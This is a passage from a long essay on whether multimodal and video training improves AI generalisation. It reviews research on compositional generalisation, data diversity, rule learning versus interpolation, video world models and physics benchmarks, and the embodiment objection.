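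*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to relying on similarity at all. It argues that measures based on correlation can't establish what a representation is about, because a vector that correlates with dogs may also correlate with parks, leads or the word "dog". The paper suggests looking instead at what a model can do with its representations.

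## Whether wider coverage leads to better generalisation

Training on images has little effect on how well a model predicts text, but it might still make the model more general. A model trained on data that covers more of the world should handle new situations better, such as a kitchen with an unfamiliar layout. The case for multimodal scaling depends on this, because no dataset will contain every situation that a generally intelligent system would face.

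A developer can add to a dataset in several ways that affect a model very differently, though people call them all "more data". Another thousand photographs of red apples add more examples of the same thing. Photographs of quinces add a new kind of thing, and a photograph of an apple in a washing machine adds a new combination of familiar things.

### Why combinations outrun any dataset

Suppose the world contained only 1,000 objects and 1,000 attributes, such as *red*, *melted* and *tiny*. They would make

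1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million pairs

A developer could perhaps collect a hundred photographs of each. Adding 1,000 places brings the number of combinations to a billion, and one photograph of each would take two and a half times as many pictures as there are in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. Adding 1,000 actions brings it to a trillion, which is about the number of photographs people take in a year.

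Real image collections cover much less than their size would allow, because people photograph the same things over and over. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) paired nouns with adjectives from LAION-400M and found that most of the combinations were absent. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never occurred.

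However, the trillion combinations have only 4,000 parts. A model that learned each part separately, and learned how to combine them, could handle most of the combinations without seeing them in training. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. If training produces it, a finite dataset can prepare a model for a practically unlimited range of situations. If not, adding video covers only a few of the missing combinations.

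### How much data one concept takes

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how a model's performance on a concept depends on how often that concept appeared in its training data. They tested 34 models from the early 2020s, trained on five public datasets. Ten were versions of CLIP and 24 were image generators. For each of 4,029 concepts, they counted the training examples in which the concept appeared in both the picture and its caption.

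Performance rose in a straight line only as frequency rose exponentially. For recognition, the relation is roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pictures that show the concept)

If b is 10 percentage points (an invented figure), a concept with 1,000 pictures scores 10 points higher than one with 100. The next 10 points take 9,000 more pictures, and the 10 after that take 90,000 more.

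Near-copies of the test pictures don't explain the trend, which persisted in a model trained on the 150 million pictures left after the researchers removed the 50 million most similar to the tests. But the study compares different concepts, and rare ones may also be harder to recognise. A particular model of airliner is both rarer than a dog and easier to mistake for something else. The formula may therefore overstate how much one concept would gain from extra pictures.

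The five datasets came from different sources and filters, yet concepts that were rare in one were usually rare in the others. Crawling more of the web therefore mostly adds pictures of things that are already common. If a dataset grew tenfold in the same proportions, a concept with ten pictures would gain 90, while a concept with a million would gain nine million that would hardly improve the model.

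### Familiar things in unusual company

Common things can still be hard to recognise in unusual pairings. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) took the 21,718 words that each appeared over 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions, which can form about 236 million pairs. To separate how rare a pair is from how rare its words are, they used PMI, introduced earlier, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict.

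They had an image generator draw 200,000 pictures of such pairs and asked a CLIP model to name the main object. CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5 per cent of pairs with the highest PMI than on the 5 per cent with the lowest. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger models, at 14.8 points for the smallest version of CLIP and 13.4 for the largest.

Image generators also learn from the web, so they may draw unusual pairs badly. Qu and Xie avoided most of this problem in a second test by pasting a small picture of another object onto real photographs. Accuracy was up to 10 points lower when the two objects rarely occurred together. Further training on pasted pictures cut this gap to 1 point but made little difference on generated pictures, so the model had probably learned to ignore pasted objects rather than to handle unusual pairs.

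Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They searched two standard photograph collections for scenes whose objects had each appeared in CLIP's training data, but never all together. Given a caption, CLIP ranked the right photograph among its top ten about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. They could predict its success from the geometric mean of the objects' own frequencies. For one object with a million training pictures and another with 100, that is

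√(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000

Doubling the count of either object raises this average by the same amount, but doubling the rarer object's count takes only 100 more pictures. On this evidence, a developer should collect more pictures of rare things and not worry much about pairing them.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model can often find the photograph of a skier with an umbrella by detecting only the umbrella. Wiedemer and colleagues also counted a scene with five objects as new if no training picture contained all five, even if every pair of them was common. CLIP seems to handle most new combinations in everyday photographs. When the objects rarely appear together, it seems to lose perhaps 10 to 15 points of accuracy, but it doesn't fail completely.

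### More images, more values or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on simple pictures so that they could control exactly which combinations a model had seen. With n colours and n shapes, there are n × n possible combinations. During training, each colour appeared with only k of the shapes, and each shape with only k of the colours. The classifier had to name both the colour and the shape, and the researchers tested it on the combinations they had left out. They did the same with other pairs of concepts, such as a handwritten digit and its colour.

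With n = 3 and k = 2, the classifiers were nearly perfect on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. Accuracy at reading digits, for example, fell by about 78 per cent. Performance on new combinations improved when the training data included more values, such as more colours, and also when it included more combinations of the same values. But with four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on new combinations than on familiar ones.

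This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used k = 1. If every red thing in training is a square and every square is red, nothing in the pictures distinguishes the meaning of "red" from the meaning of "square", and more red squares wouldn't help any learner. The test confirms that more examples can't replace missing combinations, but it doesn't rule out that they help once the combinations are informative.

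A newer experiment fills this gap. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small image generators on coloured shapes. They fixed the total number of pictures at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 and varied how many of the combinations those pictures covered. Covering more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones, although it left fewer pictures of each. Adding pictures of the same combinations brought no consistent gain. With about 15,000 pictures, the results depended on how many colours the model had seen each shape in:

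| Colours seen with each shape, on average | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 40% |
| 4 | 59 to 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

Adding colours helped the models draw familiar shapes in colours they had not been paired with in training, even when the models saw the same share of the combinations. This is because a quarter of 16 colours is four, while a quarter of eight is only two, so the models saw each shape in more colours. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* describes a similar result from an earlier language experiment, in which adding verbs to a set of simple commands let a model use "jump" in commands where it had never seen the word.

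*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar result for a robot that follows commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robot always practised a third of the possible commands. It succeeded at 85.1 per cent of new commands when its vocabulary allowed 180 in total, but at only 29 per cent when its vocabulary allowed 48. Part of the difference may come from practice, since the robot practised 60 commands with the larger vocabulary and 16 with the smaller one.

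These results are among the better reasons to expect multimodal data to improve generalisation. Training on new kinds of things can help a model handle familiar ones, by showing which features go together only by coincidence.

### Why two combinations per value can be enough

Uselis and colleagues also proved that a model needs very few combinations if it represents them in the right way. Suppose its vector for a picture is simply the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector:

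vector(red square) = red + square

This grid combines three colours with three shapes. Each colour and each shape appears in two training combinations, and the other cells show how to work out the vectors of the unseen combinations.

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | Seen | Seen | Red circle − green circle + green triangle |
| **Green** | Green circle − red circle + red square | Seen | Seen |
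| **Blue** | Seen | Blue square − red square + red circle | Seen |

Written out, the first of these is

(red + circle) − (green + circle) + (green + triangle) = red + triangle

Subtracting the green circle from the red circle gives the difference between red and green, and adding that difference to a green triangle gives a red triangle. To name the colour and shape of a new picture, the model must also be able to separate the colour vectors from the shape vectors, which the theorem assumes it can do.

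The method cannot work if each value appears in only one combination. If the only examples are a red square, a green circle and a blue triangle, no two share a colour or a shape, so subtracting one from another cannot isolate a colour.

The published proof mistakenly treats the six training combinations as six independent equations, although any five of them determine the sixth. The conclusion still holds because the solutions differ only by a fixed vector added to every colour and subtracted from every shape, which cancels in every sum.

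However, two combinations per value are not always enough. Suppose the training pictures show red and green only on squares and circles, and blue and yellow only on triangles and stars. Every colour and shape appears in two combinations, but no chain of subtractions leads from red to triangles. The theorem holds because its training combinations form a single connected loop. A picture that links two separate parts of the grid therefore helps much more than one that repeats an existing link.

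With 1,000 objects and 1,000 attributes, showing each object and each attribute in two combinations takes 2,000 of the million possible pairs. On most of the datasets in the grid experiment, the classifiers passed 90 per cent accuracy on new combinations only after seeing at least three-quarters of the grid, which here would be 750,000 pairs. That estimate is probably too high, because the grids were small. If the number of combinations per object or attribute matters more than the share of the grid, as Sethi and colleagues' results suggest, six for each would take only 6,000 pairs. Nobody has run such an experiment at real-world scale.

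### How far pretrained models have this structure

Uselis and colleagues tested the theorem's method on CLIP and on DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. They estimated each value's vector from two combinations, then used those vectors to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy for at least one concept. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2 did best on shapes, sizes and angles. However, no model came close to the perfect score that fully additive vectors would give.

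A follow-up paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), measured how much of the variation in a model's vectors a sum of parts can explain. A score of 1 would mean the vectors are perfectly additive. CLIP, DINO and SigLIP models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with higher scores were better at recognising new combinations.

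The follow-up also proves a partial converse. For concepts with two values each and a simple linear classifier, a model that generalises reliably from any suitable training set must have additive vectors, with each concept's direction at right angles to the others. CLIP and DINO only partly have this structure, although they were trained on far more pictures than any of the grid experiments used.

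Additive vectors also can't distinguish scenes that combine the same parts differently. A red square beside a blue circle has the same four parts as a blue square beside a red circle, so both have the same sum. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out how attributes attach to objects and how objects relate to each other. A kitchen robot needs to know whether the plate is on the cup or the cup is on the plate, so even a model with a perfect score on these tests would have solved only the easier part of the problem.

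### When breadth beats depth

In the experiment by Tong and colleagues described earlier, models answered questions about pictures better after training on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of other data, even plain text, than after training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Tong and colleagues found the same pattern with recordings of robot navigation. Replacing half of the 100 billion tokens with general data improved results, and video was the best replacement.

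This is probably because visual questions resemble each other, so the model learns little from the last 80 billion tokens of them. But all the models had trained on visual questions before the test, so the experiment shows only that breadth improves a skill the model has trained on. It is harder to tell whether breadth also helps with skills the model has never trained on.

Some evidence comes from agents that use software tools. *DIVE* (2026) widened the training data from one domain to four while keeping it at 12,000 examples, and the agents did better on unfamiliar tasks. Agents trained on more examples without the added variety did not catch up, and on most of the tests they eventually fell further behind as examples were added.

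*Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) found that computer-use agents improved more when developers added both task types and modalities than when they added data in one modality. Its comparisons suggested that the variety of tasks was the main cause. Some of the apparent benefit of multimodal data may therefore come from varied tasks, which developers could also get from text.

Diversity also has a drawback, which Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) measured in *Facts in Stats* using very small language models. They invented 100 facts and ten templates (patterns of surrounding text), and varied how many templates each fact appeared in. Every fact appeared about equally often in total. They then tested whether the model could recall a fact in a template where it had never seen that fact.

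After 3,000 training steps, models trained on data of intermediate diversity did best, but by 16,000 steps those trained on high-diversity data had caught up. In two of the three setups, models trained on very low-diversity data never learned to recall facts in new templates. They were almost perfect on templates they had seen, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the failure.

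If large models behave in the same way, a short training run is a poor guide to the value of a diverse mixture. A developer who adds video in a small experiment might see slower learning and give up, even though the same mixture would have produced a better model in a longer run. This is speculative, since the models tested had only four layers. The results also don't justify adding data indiscriminately, because the benefit came from seeing the same facts in new contexts, which an unrelated modality might not provide.

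### Filling in gaps or learning rules

Sceptics hold that neural networks only interpolate, estimating the answer to a new case from similar cases in training. Others hold that networks can learn rules that apply well beyond their data. Researchers often try to settle the question by testing a model outside its training range. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that a system that has only fitted its examples locally should usually fail on cases outside that range, while one with a deeper understanding should sometimes succeed.

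The image generators that Sethi and colleagues trained mostly failed such tests. One, trained to draw circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, was 97 per cent accurate on unseen sizes within that range and 52 per cent accurate outside it. Every run succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above. Models trained to draw between two and seven circles were right about half the time when asked for none, one, eight or nine. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no clear difference.

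A change in design could matter much more than extra data. When the model received the requested size through a standard sinusoidal encoding instead of a simple linear one, accuracy outside the range was only 7 per cent. Results also varied by chance. Of ten models trained to rotate an arrow, identical except for their random starting points, four handled every unseen angle and three failed badly near the angle farthest from their training data. Models trained on the same data can evidently learn either a rule or only a rough fit.

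These were tiny models, but the researchers also tested eight pretrained image generators on the same skills. The best drew the right number of objects 58 per cent of the time, and none followed the requested size.

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built a test in which interpolation must give the wrong answer. The model sees a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and predicts how the row will change. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Gray never graded the model on one of the eight possible three-cell patterns.

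Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, for which the right answer is 1. The three patterns that differ from it by one cell (110, 101 and 011) all give 0, so a model that goes by similarity will answer 0. Small transformers still learned the right answer in 47 of 60 longer runs, but in only 8 of 80 shorter ones.

They could do so because the model had to predict several steps ahead, and a wrong guess about the hidden pattern led to errors in later predictions that Gray did grade. Gray showed that two steps of data fully determine the missing answer, but one step does not. The experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate, but Gray leaves open how often large language models learn rules in this way.

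It is hard to be sure that a large model's training data didn't contain the answer to a test question. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) deals with this by inventing rules of grammar. In one invented language, speakers alternate between putting the object first and putting the verb first. A search of several text collections found none of the distinctive prompts or answers, and the paper concludes that the models work with abstract meaning. Copying can't explain such results, but word order and alternation are both familiar ideas, so the test only covers new combinations of familiar parts.

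Scale may be enough for that kind of generalisation. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that simply increasing data and model size leads to it, provided the training data sufficiently covers the range of tasks. Uselis and colleagues also found that success depends on coverage, so the two sets of findings are less opposed than the titles suggest.

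Part of the dispute is about terminology. Sethi and colleagues call a new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar shape interpolation, while Uselis and colleagues call it out-of-distribution. A red triangle that a model has never seen lies between its training examples if the model represents colour and shape separately, but outside them if it represents only whole pictures. Learning a rule can therefore bring a case that was far from the training examples close to them.

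The value of a new modality then depends on whether its data eliminate some of the rules that fit the existing data. More photographs of apples on tables rarely do this, because many different rules fit them. A recording of someone pushing an apple off the table eliminates some of those rules, much as the second step of data did in Gray's experiment.

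## What models learn about the physical world by predicting video

People who make the information argument place most hope in video because it shows things happening. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey, calls vision the dominant sense through which people learn about the world. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) adds that video, unlike text or still images, shows motion, physical contact and cause and effect unfolding over time. A written account of a falling cup seldom records how fast it fell or how far the pieces went. Video is also plentiful and needs no labels, since the later frames show whether a prediction was right.

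Training on video might teach a model physics, even if it does little for the model's command of text. The model would learn the physics in the form of a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes video generation as a direct route to a world model. Sceptics reply that a model can make convincing videos just by learning how things usually look.

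### Predicting pixels or predicting a summary

A model trained to predict video can waste much of its training on unpredictable details such as leaves moving in the wind. If a ball rolling past a tree affects 200 pixels and the leaves affect 20,000, the leaves can contribute a hundred times as much to the prediction error.

With squared error, the expected error at each pixel is

expected error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

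If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, a grey blur. The expected error is still 0.25, and more training can't reduce it.

Yann LeCun's alternative is the JEPA, introduced earlier, which predicts vectors instead of pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a study that LeCun co-wrote, trained one on more than a million hours of video. It learns as follows:

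1. The program cuts a clip into blocks 16 pixels square and two frames deep, then hides some of them. A clip of 16 frames, each 256 pixels square, has 2,048 blocks.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the vectors for those blocks.
4. A copy of the encoder reads the whole clip. The loss is the absolute difference between its vectors for the hidden blocks and the predicted ones.

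If the encoder gave every clip the same vector, the predictor would always be right, but the vectors would contain no information about the video. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues don't directly train the copy of the encoder that produces the vectors to be predicted. They set its parameters to a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. The encoder can then leave out details the predictor could never get right, such as the positions of individual leaves, and keep the path of a ball.

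The success of video generators is the main reply to LeCun. Most of them learn by removing noise, and each clip they generate shows one plausible outcome instead of the average of all possible ones, so the leaves are sharp. The unpredictable part of the error is also the same for every model, so it doesn't change which model is best. The only part of LeCun's objection that remains is that a generator must use some of its parameters to draw leaves.

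LeCun points out that people who imagine a glass breaking don't predict where each splinter will land. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese article on rival approaches to world models, reports that Danijar Hafner of Google DeepMind doubts that a model should compress the world so heavily. Someone walking barefoot would want at least a rough idea of where the splinters went. Hafner led the work on Dreamer 4, which learns to reproduce pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space.

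The two methods can also be combined by training an image generator on abstract vectors. Tong and colleagues trained models to remove noise from several kinds of image vector. Models that used vectors from encoders built to recognise things generated better images, and answered more questions about images correctly, than models that used vectors from networks built to reproduce pixels. This was true even when the recognition encoder had never trained on text.

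### Testing for surprise

Psychologists study what babies know about physics by showing them a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Babies tend to look longer at the event they didn't expect. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted this test for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They measured how far the model's predicted vectors were from the real ones, and counted the model as correct if this error was larger for the impossible video than for the possible one.

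V-JEPA was right on 98 per cent of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, where guessing would give 50 per cent. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did little better than an untrained network. But V-JEPA scored only 66 and 62 per cent on two other benchmarks, and a smaller version did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions. Garrido and colleagues also caution that pixel prediction might still work. VideoMAEv2 was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting pixels rather than vectors.

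In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) used a harder benchmark, IntPhys 2, with moving cameras and more realistic lighting.

| Model | Video in training | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours, from mixed sources | 52% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from cameras on children's heads | 50% |
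| VideoMAE | The same 472 hours | 53% |
| People | | 96% |

V-JEPA 2 had over 13,000 times as much video as the model trained on tutorials but did no better. The models also differ in size, and every score is close to chance, so the test can't show much about which training works best. But the results suggest that V-JEPA's score of 98 per cent on IntPhys overstated what it had learned. Su and colleagues suspect that a model also needs data about its own movements.

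Assran and colleagues found small gains from extra video on other tasks. Training on 22 million videos instead of 2 million raised average accuracy by one point across six tests of recognising actions and objects. Filtering a large YouTube collection raised it by 1.4 points. However, they filtered the collection to resemble the training sets of several datasets, three of which also supplied tests, so some of that gain may have come from training on videos more like those in the tests.

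### Inside and outside the training range

Controlling all of a video generator's training data allows a clean test of whether it has learned a physical law. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators from scratch on simulated videos of balls moving at a steady speed, colliding or falling. The models received the first three frames and had to generate the rest.

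For steady motion, the best-trained model's speed error was 0.012 on new videos within the training range, barely above the 0.010 that the measuring method gives even on correct videos. For balls with speeds or sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427, over 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

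The models seemed to copy the nearest training example. Kang and colleagues trained one on videos of fast balls moving in both directions, then showed it a slow ball moving right. Sometimes the ball reversed direction after the first few frames, apparently because the closest training example was moving left. In another experiment, every ball in the training videos was red and every square was blue. When the first frames showed a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 such tests.

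New combinations went much better. In a more complicated simulation, each scene had a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. People then judged how many of the generated videos broke the laws of physics:

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
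| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos rose along with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. But the model trained on six combinations already did well on those six, so more videos of them would probably have taught it little. This agrees with the earlier evidence that covering more combinations helps more than repeating the same ones.

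These generators had fewer than 500 million parameters and were trained only on videos of simple moving shapes. Ordinary video includes balls moving at almost every speed, so a model trained on it would rarely have to predict motion at speeds outside its training range. When Kang and colleagues left out some pairs of speeds for two colliding balls, the model still did well if the missing pairs were surrounded by ones it had trained on. Even so, the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists copying the closest training example as a continuing weakness of video models, along with difficulty handling contact between solid objects and conservation of momentum.

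### What Veo 3 can do without special training

Large commercial video generators can do tasks they weren't specifically trained for. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, and it answered with an eight-second video. They tried 62 tasks informally, with 12 attempts at each, and measured performance more carefully on seven tasks. Veo 3 could outline objects, show a burrito being rolled and solve simple mazes by moving a red circle along the path to a green one.

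Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. Counting the best of ten attempts is generous, because if all the mazes were equally hard, a model with a one-in-seven chance of solving a maze on each attempt would score about as well as Veo 3 did.

Veo 3 was much worse at some abstract puzzles. One puzzle showed how an object had changed, and Veo 3 had to change another object in the same way. It could handle changes of colour and size, but did worse than random guessing when the object had been rotated or reflected.

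Some of Veo 3's successes may be due to a language model that rewrites the instruction before Veo 3 generates anything. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the sudokus. They found that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture, so the maze results are better evidence of what the video model can do.

The results also depended on how Wiedemer and colleagues presented the task. Veo 3 separated objects more accurately when they asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because green screens are common in film-making. In a task that involved completing a symmetrical pattern, success rates differed by up to 64 percentage points between the best and worst instructions. The researchers reasonably conclude that their scores understate what the model can do, but the better results with green also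 suggest that it works best when a task resembles common footage. The model may also have seen examples of tasks that nobody trained it for, since people post plenty of videos of mazes and burritos.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* They judged that it has "some potential" as a visual reasoner, but found that it often failed when the object it had to find was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

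### Current scores on physics

The newest video generators still get much of basic physics wrong. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight of them on 40 tasks, using a program that measures the motion in each video and checks it against a physical law. For example, a ball dropped from rest should fall four times as far in two seconds as in one. The program can check ratios like this without knowing the scale of the picture.

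A separate model first rates, from 0 to 100, whether the objects stay consistent and visible. The total is

score = 0.15 × consistency + 0.85 × physics

with physics counted as zero if consistency is below 80. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came top with an average of 57.8.

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | Best of eight models | Worst of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 99.0 | 93.1 |
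| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 96.2 | 0.0 |
| Decreasing height of bounces | 90.8 | 90.8 | 0.0 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 5.0 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 57.8 | 18.8 |

Even the low average free-fall score of 26.6 overstates how well the videos followed physics. Every video passed the consistency check, which is worth 12 to 15 points, so the average physics score must have been only about 14 to 17 out of 100.

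Several of the easiest tasks, such as the connected vessels and a hanging chain, involve objects that settle into a stable position. A model could learn what those positions look like from photographs. Free fall and collisions depend on motion from moment to moment, which video was supposed to add. Seedance's high score for bouncing is an exception.

The exam demands more than an everyday understanding of physics. Many people would struggle to draw a falling ball at exactly the right heights, or to predict that the water level drops when ice with a stone in it melts, because the stone displaces less water once it sinks. The scoring program gave simple animations with correct physics an average of 97.5, so it can recognise correct physics in simple cases. Its reliability on realistic videos is less certain. It ranked pairs of videos in the same order as a human judge 52 per cent of the time,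 while human judges agreed with each other 57 per cent of the time. I wouldn't read much into Seedance's three-point lead over the runner-up, MiniMax H3, but the low scores on free fall are too consistent to dismiss.

### Whether generators know more than they show

A generator might represent physics correctly and still produce video that gets it wrong. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for physical knowledge inside three generators that learned by removing noise. They ran the process backwards on real clips, towards pure noise, and recorded the network's vectors along the way. Then they fitted a linear formula that used these vectors to tell possible events from impossible ones, and tested it on other clips.

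The formula was right 81 per cent of the time with a small model called WAN, averaged over IntPhys and another benchmark. The same method was right 71 per cent of the time with a version of V-JEPA 2. All three generators beat every version of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE tested. The method was right only 50 per cent of the time with the compressed video that the generators take as input, so the information must have emerged inside the network that removes the noise.

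This result weakens the case that a model must predict abstract vectors to learn physics. It also seems to conflict with the generators' output. Later models from two of the same families, Wan2.2 and CogVideoX1.5, averaged only 35.7 and 18.8 on Gao and colleagues' exam. One explanation is that a model can contain information without using it to draw the next frame. Another is that the tests measure different abilities, since noticing that a ball has vanished is much easier than drawing its fall at the right speed. Esmati and colleagues also had to fit their formula to labelled examples of possible and impossible events, whereas Garrido and colleagues used only V-JEPA's own prediction errors.

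### What general video adds to navigation

Tong and colleagues offer the best evidence that a model can use what it learns from ordinary video in other tasks. Their navigation model takes four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written as numbers in text, then predicts the next view. To plan a route, the program tries 120 sequences of movements at a time and looks for one whose predicted final view matches a picture of the goal.

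As described earlier, replacing half of the navigation data with general video gave better routes than training on navigation data alone. Tong and colleagues also varied the share of navigation data while keeping the total at 200 billion tokens. Performance levelled off once navigation data made up 1 per cent of the total. The model could also follow some instructions unlike any in the navigation data, such as "get out of the shadow!", though the only evidence for this is a set of examples.

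They conclude that the ability comes mainly from general training. This is encouraging for developers, because robot recordings are much scarcer than ordinary video. But 1 per cent of 200 billion tokens is still 2 billion, or nearly 8 million frames at 256 tokens each, counting any repeats. Adding captioned images or plain text also improved the routes, so only part of the benefit is specific to video. And navigation mostly tests whether a model can predict how a scene looks from a different position, since a robot can drive past a stack of boxes without knowing what would happen if it hit them.

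### What counts as a world model

Developers disagree about whether a video generator is a world model. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* defines a physical world model as one that simulates the real world according to physical laws. By that standard, a generator that gets free fall wrong doesn't qualify. Under the looser definition used here, any system that predicts how a situation will change is a world model, even if it's a poor one.

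Wang Zhongyuan, the head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, rejects the label for video generators. In *对话智源王仲远* (董, 2026), an interview in Chinese, Wang points out that such a model will generate a herd of flying pigs, and warns that a robot relying on it might infer that it could fly too. Wang wants models to predict the next physical state instead of the next word or frame. These models would have to get the physics right, trace effects back to actions and stay consistent over long periods.

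Wang is also dissatisfied with LeCun's approach, because predicting changes in a visual summary is not the same as predicting changes in the physical world. The academy is combining language with abstract visual representations in a model called Physis. Wang describes the current version, 0.1, as very early.

People can imagine flying pigs too, and a model that draws them on request hasn't made a false prediction, so they are a weak objection. Wang also gives a better example. If the camera turns away from a clock and comes back ten seconds later, the clock should have moved on by ten seconds. To get this right, the model has to keep track of the clock while it is out of view, and making the picture smooth and realistic isn't enough. Wang showed Physis getting the clock right in a demonstration.

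LeCun thinks that a system needs a world model to foresee the consequences of its actions, and that learning to predict abstract summaries is the most promising way to get one. 蒋 reports that LeCun regards a world model as only one part of an intelligent system. Hafner, however, thinks that a system able to represent the rules of the world would be very close to general intelligence.

Two companies already use the name for products. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes Marble, which turns a written description into a consistent three-dimensional scene. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a landscape that a user can explore for several minutes, and can add rain on request. 蒋 considers Marble a generator of 3D video and Genie 3 a video-game simulator. Wang objects to Marble because the shape of a scene doesn't determine how it will behave. A model could reproduce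 a glass and a steel cup perfectly without representing that only the glass can shatter.

Genie has a stronger claim than an ordinary video generator because its predictions depend on what the user does. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* explains, it learned this from video without any record of the actions. One part of the model assigns a code, a, to the change between one frame and the next, and another part learns to predict the next frame's representation, z, from the current one and the code:

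next z = F(current z, a)

A user can then choose the codes and see what happens. The codes have consistent effects, but they may not correspond to physical actions. They also come only from what changes on the screen, so they would miss an action with no visible effect, such as gripping a jar lid harder before it starts to turn.

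## Whether a model must act as well as watch

Training on video shows a model what happens when people act, but the model never acts itself. The embodiment objection is that multimodal training therefore can't produce general intelligence, however much video it includes. Benjamin Spiegel makes this argument in roughly four steps in an essay in The Gradient.

1. General intelligence includes solving physical problems, and manipulating symbols is not enough to solve many of them.
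2. Text, pictures and recorded actions are products of human intelligence. People took hundreds of thousands of years to work out the concepts in them. A model trained on the results copies those concepts without learning how to form new ones.
3. Training on separate modalities cuts the connections between them. Even if a model puts words and pictures in the same vector space, much of the meaning lies in the separate parts that turn the vectors back into words or pictures.
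4. A generally intelligent system must therefore learn by interacting with an environment from the start, and abilities such as reading and seeing should grow out of that interaction.

### Physical skill and intelligence as such

The essay makes separate claims about physical skill and intelligence, which need different evidence. If sweeping a floor takes more than symbols, that counts against training on text alone, but not against adding recordings of robots sweeping floors, which contain the movements that text leaves out. Experiments with robots can show whether such recordings are enough.

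The claim about intelligence concerns the ability to form a lasting new concept from a few examples, which Spiegel considers basic to general intelligence. A robot could sweep perfectly without this ability, which even a system with no body might have. Learning from finished products doesn't rule it out either, since some students who learn calculus from textbooks go on to invent new mathematics. Spiegel could reply that these students had already learned how to form concepts by handling things as children, but that claim needs separate evidence.

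Interaction also doesn't have to involve a body, since a model that writes a program and runs it is testing its ideas too.

### What recordings leave open about cause and effect

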